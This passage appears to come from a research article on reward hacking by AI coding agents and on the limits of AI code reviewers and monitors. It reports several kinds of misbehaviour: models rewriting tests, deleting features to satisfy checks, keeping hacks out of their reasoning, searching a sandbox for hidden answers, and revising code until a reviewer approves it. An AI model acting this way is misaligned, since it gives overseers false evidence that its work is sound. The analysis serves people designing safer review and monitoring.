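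In two other tasks, the researchers combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier problems. In one, a model answered medical questions and could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing details. Compared with no monitor, the improved judge setup reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points in the medical task and 86.2 in the biography task. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and hacks the researchers already knew how to identify.

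#### Checks that don't rely on a judge

A monitor can be harder to fool if it checks something precise. In the arithmetic experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, a model could cheat only by rewriting the test or changing the puzzle's numbers or target. A program could detect either change by comparing the files before and after, regardless of how the model explained it.

Khalifa and colleagues used this information to penalise cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had cheated heavily after fine-tuning on a few bad examples. Without a penalty, any answer that passed earned 1 point. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all cut cheating to below 20% of attempts, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Cheating also fell on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the cheating rate among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

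The researchers didn't test whether the model learned to hide its cheating. Hiding it would have been difficult in the arithmetic task because the file comparison caught every way of cheating. Few security faults are as easy to define as cheating was in that task. A program can detect that an agent edited a protected test file, but it can't generally determine whether a new ownership check covers every route to an invoice.

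Instructions were less reliable than penalties. When Khalifa and colleagues told the model not to alter the tests, cheating fell quickly, but the stricter version of the prompt also reduced correct answers to zero. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking in four models but did not prevent it. When the prompt prohibited hacking, the models' written reasoning often disguised it.

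Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result in the arithmetic experiment. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. But this filter used exact knowledge of the correct answers, which a company collecting merged pull requests wouldn't have.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hack

A model can hack its reward without revealing this in its reasoning, even if nobody penalises the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In the coding task, they asked for a correct program but rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. Between 59% and 67% of these models' programs fit that pattern, compared with 11% to 15% from models trained with the right reward.

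An AI monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the final answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks across the coding task and two others. In a task with a word limit, for instance, the models reasoned about staying within the limit and then far exceeded it. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the reasoning followed the prompt while training shaped the answer separately. This differs from the concealment that Baker and colleagues found, because training never rewarded the models for hiding anything from a monitor.

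Yan and Hewitt made the models' reasoning more informative. They had a language model compare answers that had earned different rewards and infer what the training was actually rewarding. When they added this description to the prompts during training, the models began to state the aim openly, and one wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". Two measures of how well a monitor could use the reasoning improved by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. The method could help a developer discover that an AI reviewer is rewarding something unintended, though it doesn't stop the hack.

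In some cases, OpenAI has also accidentally given the LLM judges that helped set the reward access to its models' reasoning. It found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out effects that were harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

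Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function, and that the error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood warns that later models could inherit misleading habits if developers train them on these models' reasoning. The OpenAI cases suggest that limited exposure doesn't always cause obvious concealment, but the experiments show why developers try to avoid exposing the reasoning at all.

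An AI reviewer that approves merges often won't see the coding agent's reasoning. Even if that reasoning were honest, the reviewer could still approve code with a fault it didn't recognise.

### How often current agents look for shortcuts

Recent measurements across several models focus on whether agents seek out answers or exploit flaws in the task, rather than whether they game an AI reviewer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. The agents could read the code but not edit it. Gui blocked network access and removed later commits from the repositories so that the official fixes were unavailable.

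Nearly every model searched for an answer anyway. Some looked through Git's internal storage for deleted commits, and others scanned the disk for a newer copy of the software or the hidden tests. MiniMax's M2.7 and M3.1 Flash each took actions on Gui's list of suspicious actions in nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg, a video program, and LLVM, a set of compiler tools. Kimi K2.7 Code did so in only one of the ten, where inspecting the installed packages was a reasonable way to investigate a build failure. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in that task and in none of the other 19.

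More models tended to make such attempts on harder tasks. Gui argues that the models learned these habits in earlier training environments where answers had leaked. This is plausible, since the Qwen team saw shortcuts spread during unmonitored training. But Gui didn't compare the models before and after training, and some of the listed commands, such as those that look through installed libraries, can have legitimate uses. The study also left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen family.

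*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports much higher rates when a working shortcut is available. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted flaws, such as overlap between the training and test data. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked its reward most often, at a rate of 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Five agents hacked more than half the time. A prompt warning them not to rely on strategies that wouldn't work on new data reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

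Some of these agents may have used the flawed data without noticing the problem, but in code review an unnoticed shortcut can be as harmful as a deliberate one if the reviewer approves the result. The difference between Opus 4.6 in this benchmark and Opus 4.8 in Gui's study doesn't show that newer Claude models cheat less, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating were too different.

Measured rates also depend on what the monitor can recognise. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an LLM to check agents' reasoning and actions for attempts to break the rules of its evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the LLM may miss some attempts. If training has taught an agent to make its hacks look legitimate, the true rate could be further above the measured one.

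## Revising a change until the reviewer approves it

A coding agent can drift towards whatever a reviewer accepts even if it isn't trained on the reviewer's verdicts. Revision stops at the first version the reviewer approves, whether that version fixes a fault or hides it.

Human reviewers also go through several rounds. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) collected 2,269 multi-round review tasks from real projects and tracked each defect as developers fixed it or left it open. But an agent can finish a round in minutes, so a team can easily allow it many more rounds.

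### Five looks instead of one

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 changes are unsafe, and a strict reviewer catches 80% of the unsafe changes and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. Suppose the team lets its agents revise and resubmit each blocked change, for up to five reviews in total, instead of discarding it.

If the edits fix nothing and the verdicts are independent, the reviewer must catch an unsafe change all five times to stop it. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 34 of the 50 unsafe changes get through.

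Now suppose that 70% of the rejections of unsafe changes lead to a real repair. The reviewer approves 10 unsafe changes at the first look and rejects 40. The agents repair 28 of those 40 and resubmit the other 12 without fixing the fault. The reviewer then approves two or three of those 12. After five looks, the reviewer has approved about 13 unsafe changes in total.

| | Unsafe changes merged | All changes merged | Unsafe share of merges |
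|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| One look, blocked changes discarded | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| Five looks, edits repair nothing | 34 | 984 | 3.4% |
| Five looks, 70% of rejections lead to a repair | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3% |

With the 70% repair rate, the loop merges 3 more unsafe changes than a single review does, but also 132 more safe ones, which most teams would consider a good trade. With no repairs, it merges 24 more unsafe changes and only 95 more safe ones, all of which the reviewer had first blocked by mistake. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, so the loop's value depends on whether the edits fix the code or only remove what the reviewer objected to.

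### When the reviewer keeps missing the same faults

Real verdicts are not independent, as the Django test by Shen and colleagues suggested.

At the opposite extreme, a reviewer always misses the same 10 unsafe changes and always catches the other 40. Resubmitting a caught change with cosmetic edits then achieves nothing, so only 10 unsafe changes pass however often the agents try. Assuming that reviews are independent therefore exaggerates the danger of resubmission.

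The danger comes instead from edits that move a fault to where the reviewer doesn't look. In the invoice example, the agent might make the web page's code rely on a shared function in another file, which doesn't check ownership either. If each edit has a 20% chance of hiding the fault in this way and no chance of repairing it, 34 unsafe changes pass within five looks, the same number as before. If each edit has a 70% chance of repairing the fault, a 20% chance of hiding it and a 10% chance of leaving it visible, about 19 pass. If the chance of hiding it falls to 5% and the repair rate stays the same, about 13 pass.

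Running the reviewer again on the 34 unsafe changes would catch about 27 of them if its verdicts are independent, but none if its misses are systematic. In the second case, the team would take the clean result as evidence that the changes were safe.

Actual reviewers probably fall in between. Based on the repeated reviews by Shen and colleagues, a reviewer could plausibly reverse up to 16% of its rejections each time it sees the same code again. At that rate, half of the rejected changes would pass within four more attempts without any edits. False alarms seem less likely than correct findings to recur in repeated reviews, as Farrag and Snyk both found, so asking again should help safe changes more than unsafe ones.

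### Fixing the fault or the comment

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured the repair rate directly by planting 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as which parts of a program may depend on which. Three Anthropic models tried to repair each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and what a repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

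| Model | Working alone | With findings | With findings and a warning about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 85% | 93% |

Specific findings helped every model a great deal. The last column shows the results when the checker also warned the agent that it had removed a file the pull request was meant to add. Without that warning, the agents often removed the defect by deleting the feature. Fable 5.1, the largest model, did this in 44 of 125 runs when working alone, and in 17 when it had findings but no warning.

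Wynter's company makes the checker, and the 25 pull requests are a small sample, so the exact rates may not carry over to other reviewers. How the repairs failed is more widely relevant. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then reported no more problems. Haiku repaired all four calls every time when it worked without the checker, so the partial report led to worse repairs on this pull request than no report.

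In two Python pull requests, a module that checked incoming data broke a rule by importing code from a part of the program it wasn't supposed to depend on. In 21 of the apparent repairs, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting the new behaviour, for example by removing a check on the data without adding it anywhere else. This failure is closer to a security problem, and the warning about deleted files didn't trigger because the file was still there.

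Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet comments from GitHub's Copilot, which is much closer to the AI reviewers that must approve code before it is merged. The comments made no significant difference to how often either model repaired the defects. Copilot could read the projects' guides, some of which described rules that the defects broke, but it commented mostly on general code quality. Wynter did not test whether adding the rules to Copilot's custom review instructions would have helped. When a pull request had nothing wrong, both models still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. Some of these edits come from the agents' own habits, since they usually edited correct code when asked to review it on their own.

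A team can't tell from the review thread whether an edit fixed the problem the reviewer raised. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The next edit only reformats the line, which is enough for the review platform to mark the comment as outdated. A later edit makes the function reject negative numbers, including the reviewer's −3, but it still accepts zero. Another edit fixes the problem completely, and then a change to a different function brings it back.

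Alenezi built artificial revision histories around 441 such problems. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the revisions where the problem remained. This suggests that a closed comment is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, but the programs were small and the histories artificial, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub.

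More detailed review comments can help agents fix their code, but they can also help agents get flawed code approved. In *SWE-Review*, coding agents revised 100 correctly rejected patches, and explaining the rejection raised the share of issues they resolved from 8% to 21%. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberate attempts to get flawed changes approved also succeeded more often when the reviewer explained itself fully (20.8%) than when it gave only a verdict (11.9%), but it did not test ordinary agents. The *SWE-Review* figures are the better guide for an agent that is trying to do the job, and they favour full explanations. However, they don't show how many of the unresolved patches a reviewer would have approved anyway.

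### Safety over many rounds

Repeated revision can make a program less secure even when the model isn't trying to please a reviewer. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that models asked to improve their code's security often fixed the obvious flaws but added new ones.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automatic gate prevents this. Models revised short, security-sensitive programs ten times, in response to requests such as adding a feature or making the code faster. In one version, a scanner checked each revision for known vulnerability patterns, and the system rejected any revision that added one. The gate worked by the scanner's measure, since no program ended with more serious scanner findings than it started with.

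Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the first and last versions, looking for weaknesses that the scanner couldn't detect. GPT-5-Nano's programs had become less safe in 20.8% of cases with the gate and 12.5% without it. In one case, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that validated users' input. The scanner didn't flag the deletion because the database query still matched the pattern it classified as safe.

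The percentages correspond to about 20 and 12 programs out of 96, a difference that could easily be chance, and another AI model made the judgement. The result is poor evidence that a gate makes hidden weaknesses more common, but better evidence that they can accumulate while the gate reports a perfect record. A scanner is also a simpler check than an AI reviewer, which might have noticed the missing function.

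### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking usually develops over many training steps, but in-context reward hacking happens within a single conversation or task, as a model with fixed weights revises its work in response to feedback. An early study of it, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The study started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored an essay out of 10 using a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Human graders then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the discussion or any other version of that essay.

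The judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. A separate copy of the judge that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human graders' scores. The judge could therefore grade the essays reasonably well, and scored them too high only after following the revisions. The gap between the judge's and human scores was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

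GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its scores from humans were still rising at the end. Both models are now far out of date, and essays are harder to grade objectively than code. Still, the result is a reason to have an AI reviewer judge each version afresh. The second agent in Anthropic's process does this by reading a change without the history of the session that produced it.

Feedback can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that both tests required the wrong result. Models wrote a program, saw one failing test and revised the program, for up to eight turns. A model that had already solved the problem could do well only by keeping its solution despite the failing test.

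All six models became less accurate as they revised, and for most the largest drop came at the first revision. GPT-5 often broke a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then repaired it when given a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although on the original problems it had improved with each turn. The models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often, they changed their interpretation of the task and then changed the program to match, which would be harder for a reviewer to spot.

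After reinforcement learning on this kind of task with accurate tests, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, made 855 such errors, up from 229. Some of the rise may be a side effect of improvement, because a model that writes more correct programs has more of them to spoil. When the researchers added misleading tests to the training data, the count fell to 85. The model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept feedback.

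A failing test has more authority than a reviewer's comment, and some agents can dismiss comments they think are wrong. A merge gate makes dismissing a comment harder, because the change can't merge until the reviewer approves it. In the example of 1,000 changes, the reviewer wrongly rejects about 105 versions of safe changes over the five looks. If one in ten of the resulting edits introduced a fault, and the agents later repaired faults at the 70% rate, the loop would merge about 3 more unsafe changes. The total would then be 16, including the 13 from before, compared with the 10 that pass a single look.

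### Picking the best-reviewed draft

An agent can also write several drafts of a change and submit the one that the reviewer likes best. If it writes five unsafe drafts and the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of approving each, the reviewer will approve at least one 67% of the time. The probability is the same when the reviewer looks five times at a change that the agent never repairs.

The effect can be stronger when the reviewer gives scores. Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts have a flaw that earns them top marks, because they look thorough but never run the crucial check. With one draft per task, the agent submits a flawed draft 2% of the time. If it submits the highest-scoring of 10 drafts, the figure rises to 18%, and with 50 drafts it reaches 64%, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The highest-scoring draft is also often one that the reviewer happened to overrate, whereas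 training tends to average out random variation in a reviewer's scores.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tests to judge agents' code on 30 large programming tasks. Each task had visible tests that the agents could run and hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. On one task, the agent Codex built a C compiler while a search program chose which drafts to develop. An early draft was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept a later draft, a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

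Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but much of it may be honest work that fell short. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to a team choosing between drafts, because the team can't see it from the visible score alone.

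An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), measured how the gap changes as the search goes on. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a complete AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of these programs may really have been faster but too small a part of the whole to matter, so the figures probably overstate deliberate or accidental gaming, although this does less to explain why the gap grew.

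The researchers also had the agent check its work for reward hacking whenever its visible score improved. With this check, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems. Asking an agent to review its own conduct takes little work, but it isn't a dependable substitute for a hidden test.

Adding more visible tests had mixed results too. In *SpecBench*, tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

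None of these experiments used an AI reviewer to choose between drafts, and a reviewer that read the table of stored answers would surely have rejected it. A subtler case from *SpecBench* is more worrying for code review. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a C compiler under human supervision, checking it against a respected suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have refused to compile, which the original suite had never tested. An ownership check on an invoice must also refuse some requests, and an agent can revise its code through many rounds of approval without anyone checking that the program still refuses them.

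## When the writer and the reviewer share a model family

The examples so far have assumed that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's. That is doubtful when both run on models from the same family, and more so when they run on the same model. Suppose a model writes the invoice page but leaves the gap in the mobile app, and a second copy of the model approves the change. The reviewer may have favoured the code because it resembles what the reviewer tends to write, or been more lenient because the conversation presented the code as the reviewer's own work. Or both copies may have overlooked the mobile app.

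People often treat these explanations as one bias, but they call for different experiments:

| Effect | What it means | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model rates its own output above equally good output from elsewhere | Hide the authors and compare verdicts on outputs of equal measured quality |
| Self-attribution bias | A model rates the same output more leniently when it appears to be its own work | Keep the output fixed and change how the conversation presents it |
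| Correlated errors | Two models are wrong on the same cases more often than chance predicts | Compare both models' mistakes on cases with known answers |

Removing comments and variable names might reduce self-preference, and starting a new session might reduce self-attribution bias, but neither would help if both copies of the model overlook the mobile app. All three effects can arise without coordination between the models.

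### Preferring one's own output

A reviewer that gives its own code high scores may write better code, so researchers compare its scores with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement from the score a model gives its own answer. For code, a test suite can supply the independent measure. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) counts an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, counts test passes and failures the same way, subtracts the test result from the reviewer's verdict, and averages the differences. If a model approves 8 of its own 10 programs and only 6 pass, its bias is +0.2. A reviewer with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because false approvals and false rejections cancel out in the average.

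*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour their own answers and those of related models, using human ratings as an independent measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, then scored their own and one another's answers. The analysis allowed for some judges being more lenient or more sensitive to quality than others. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings could explain. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The increases were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1, which is small but enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

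A newer study shows how easily quality can distort these measurements. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers, though no judge saw its own. If one compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst. The researchers therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

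| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave each token of other families' answers, and accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since a judge may find good answers more predictable. Answer order was a larger problem, as the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

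Neither study included code, and both used models that are now old. Code reviewers also judge one change at a time, so a seven-point preference between two chat answers doesn't mean that a reviewer from the writer's model family would approve 7% more pull requests.

Models' apparent preference for their own code may be mostly about style. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five models could recognise their own solutions to short Python problems. When a model saw one solution at a time, its accuracy was between 49% and 58%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When choosing between two solutions, GPT-5 picked its own over Grok 4 Fast's 82% of the time. But GPT-5 writes long, well-documented code, and choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 usually claimed GPT-5's solutions as their own.

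The researchers also asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying which model had written each. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own. The researchers then removed comments, documentation and type annotations from the solutions, renamed local variables and standardised the formatting. The edited programs passed the tests as often as before, but Haiku's preference disappeared. Replacing a reviewer with one from another family may therefore make little difference if the new reviewer also favours long, well-documented code.

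### Presenting code as the reviewer's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the code fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In their main coding test, a model wrote a patch for a real bug, and the researchers used the project's tests to check whether it worked. Depending on the version of the test, the model then rated the patch out of 10 in the same response, in its next response, or in a new conversation where the patch was presented as supplied by the user.

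When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a patch from its previous response, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart.

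The researchers also asked models whether to approve patches that all contained a security flaw. In one setting, presenting the patch as the model's own work made approval five times as likely. Allowing the model to reason for longer did not consistently improve the results.

A team could easily miss this bias if it tested a reviewer only on other models' code. When the researchers placed another model's patches in the same position in the conversation, the model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones 99% of the time, even though this format weakened its judgement of its own code.

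Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. When Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author, its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such labels changed scores. Ten models rated sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. The models didn't favour their own selections when there were no labels, but they scored selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

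This task had no right answer, which may have left more room for the label to influence the score. Still, a pull request often names the agent that wrote it, and that name is easy to hide from the reviewer. Based on the coding evidence, reviewing the code in a new session seems to matter more. Self-attribution bias is most likely when an agent checks its work in the session where it wrote the code, so a separate reviewer that sees only the finished change should avoid most of it. The coding experiments used single attempts at fixing a bug, so it is unclear how large the bias becomes in a session of several hours.

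### Making the same mistakes

A new session doesn't change what a model knows or tends to overlook, and a different model may overlook many of the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

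When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but only by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. According to the study's statistical model, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions strong models still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

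Correlated errors can also look like favouritism. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. This overrated models less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same company, even though the grading involved no preference for their writing.

#### The chance that both miss

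The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models chose once both were wrong, so it doesn't measure how often two reviewers would miss the same fault. For that, let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same faults. Then:

chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

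The strict reviewer in the earlier example misses 20% of the 50 unsafe changes and wrongly blocks 10% of the 950 safe ones. Suppose a team adds a second, equally accurate reviewer, and either one can block a change. Suppose also that the two reviewers' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss a fault | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes blocked |
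|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 of 50 | about 180 of 950 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 of 50 | about 138 of 950 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second reviewer stops 8 more unsafe changes but blocks about 85 more safe ones. With a correlation of 1, the reviewers always agree, so the team pays for a second review that changes neither number.

The formula also applies to a writer and a reviewer. A coding agent normally checks its code before submitting it, so it acts as the first reviewer, and the faults that reach the second are the ones it overlooked. If writer and reviewer each miss a share m of faults in general, the reviewer misses this share of the faults that the writer left in:

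m + r(1 − m)

When m is 20%, this gives a miss rate of 20% at r = 0, 60% at r = 0.5 and 100% at r = 1. A reviewer that catches 80% of the faults in a benchmark could therefore catch only 40% of those left by a closely related agent.

Correlated errors could also make it easier for training to teach an agent to game the reviewer. According to the exposure rule of Lyu and colleagues, a model tends to first exploit the fault that most often earns an undeserved reward. Suppose 5% of an agent's patches have a particular fault and it writes 256 patches per training step. A reviewer that misses the fault 20% of the time would wrongly reward about 2.6 patches per step, while a related reviewer that misses it 60% of the time would wrongly reward about 7.7. The agent would already be writing code with the fault, so it wouldn't have to discover that the reviewer often misses it. Nobody appears to have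 tested this with a coding agent and a related reviewer.

#### Reviewing one's own faults

Some evidence suggests that the correlation is well below 1. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write short programs for security-sensitive tasks, then used a mathematical solver to find inputs that would trigger vulnerabilities in some of them. They gave 89 of the vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18.

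So a model can recognise a fault it has just introduced. But every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The request for a security review also told the models what to look for. The models had written each program without a separate round of checking, so these weren't faults they had already looked for and missed.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested reviewers on faults that the writer's own checks had missed. Ten recent models worked through long series of requests in real Python projects, and hidden tests identified wrong work that an agent had submitted as complete. Each model then reviewed 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and, for each one, a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewer didn't know which model had written the code.

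None of the models was a reliable reviewer. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Every reviewer's rejection rate for wrong code was at most 15 percentage points higher than its rejection rate for correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 had a margin of 49 points at high effort in the Django test, so these figures reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the models' ability.

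The reviewers also did badly on other models' code, so a shared family can't be the main explanation. The faults may have been hard for any current model to detect, which would also lead models from different families to tend to miss the same ones.

The difference in strictness can mislead anyone comparing reviewers. If these results carry over to merge gates, a team that replaced a Claude reviewer with a GPT one would see it block much more code, both wrong and correct. The team could easily attribute the extra blocks to the new reviewer's independence, when they were mostly due to its strictness.

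### What a second model adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the material with reviews by other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The errors included wrong facts, contradictions, missing functions and failures to handle problems such as lost connections or unusual inputs.

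Song ran 900 reviews under ten conditions. Claude reviewed its own work in the session that produced it, in new sessions and in a second pass. The outside reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each reviewed the work with and without the original request. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

Using a different model for a single review had no clear benefit. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3% when it saw the request, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 24.0%. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed in the original session, barely worse than in a new one, so this experiment doesn't show the large benefit of a new session that Khullar and colleagues' work suggests.

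The clearest result came from combining reviews by different models. Together, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), whereas two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Each review was done in a new session with access only to the finished work. The 14-point gain was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as well as its independence. On the 29 pieces of work where every review succeeded, GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors across two reviews, while the mixed pair found 82. The confidence interval for this 4.1-point difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have had no advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer.

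In the main comparison, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, so even models from different companies tended to miss some of the same errors. Two Claude reviews from separate sessions overlapped more, sharing on average 52% of their combined matched findings, compared with 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. Some of that gap may be due to how many errors each model found.

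The results for code are less favourable to outside review. On the code modules, Claude's F1 score was 40.7%, while GPT-5.4's was 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored at least 40%. With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors planted in code than Claude did, but it also reported more problems that hadn't been planted. Some of those may have been real faults that Claude had introduced by accident, but the scoring counts them as false alarms.

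Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms about things they don't know. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to this kind of bias. In most of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A coding agent that believed such a comment might remove working code.

#### Problems with the experiment

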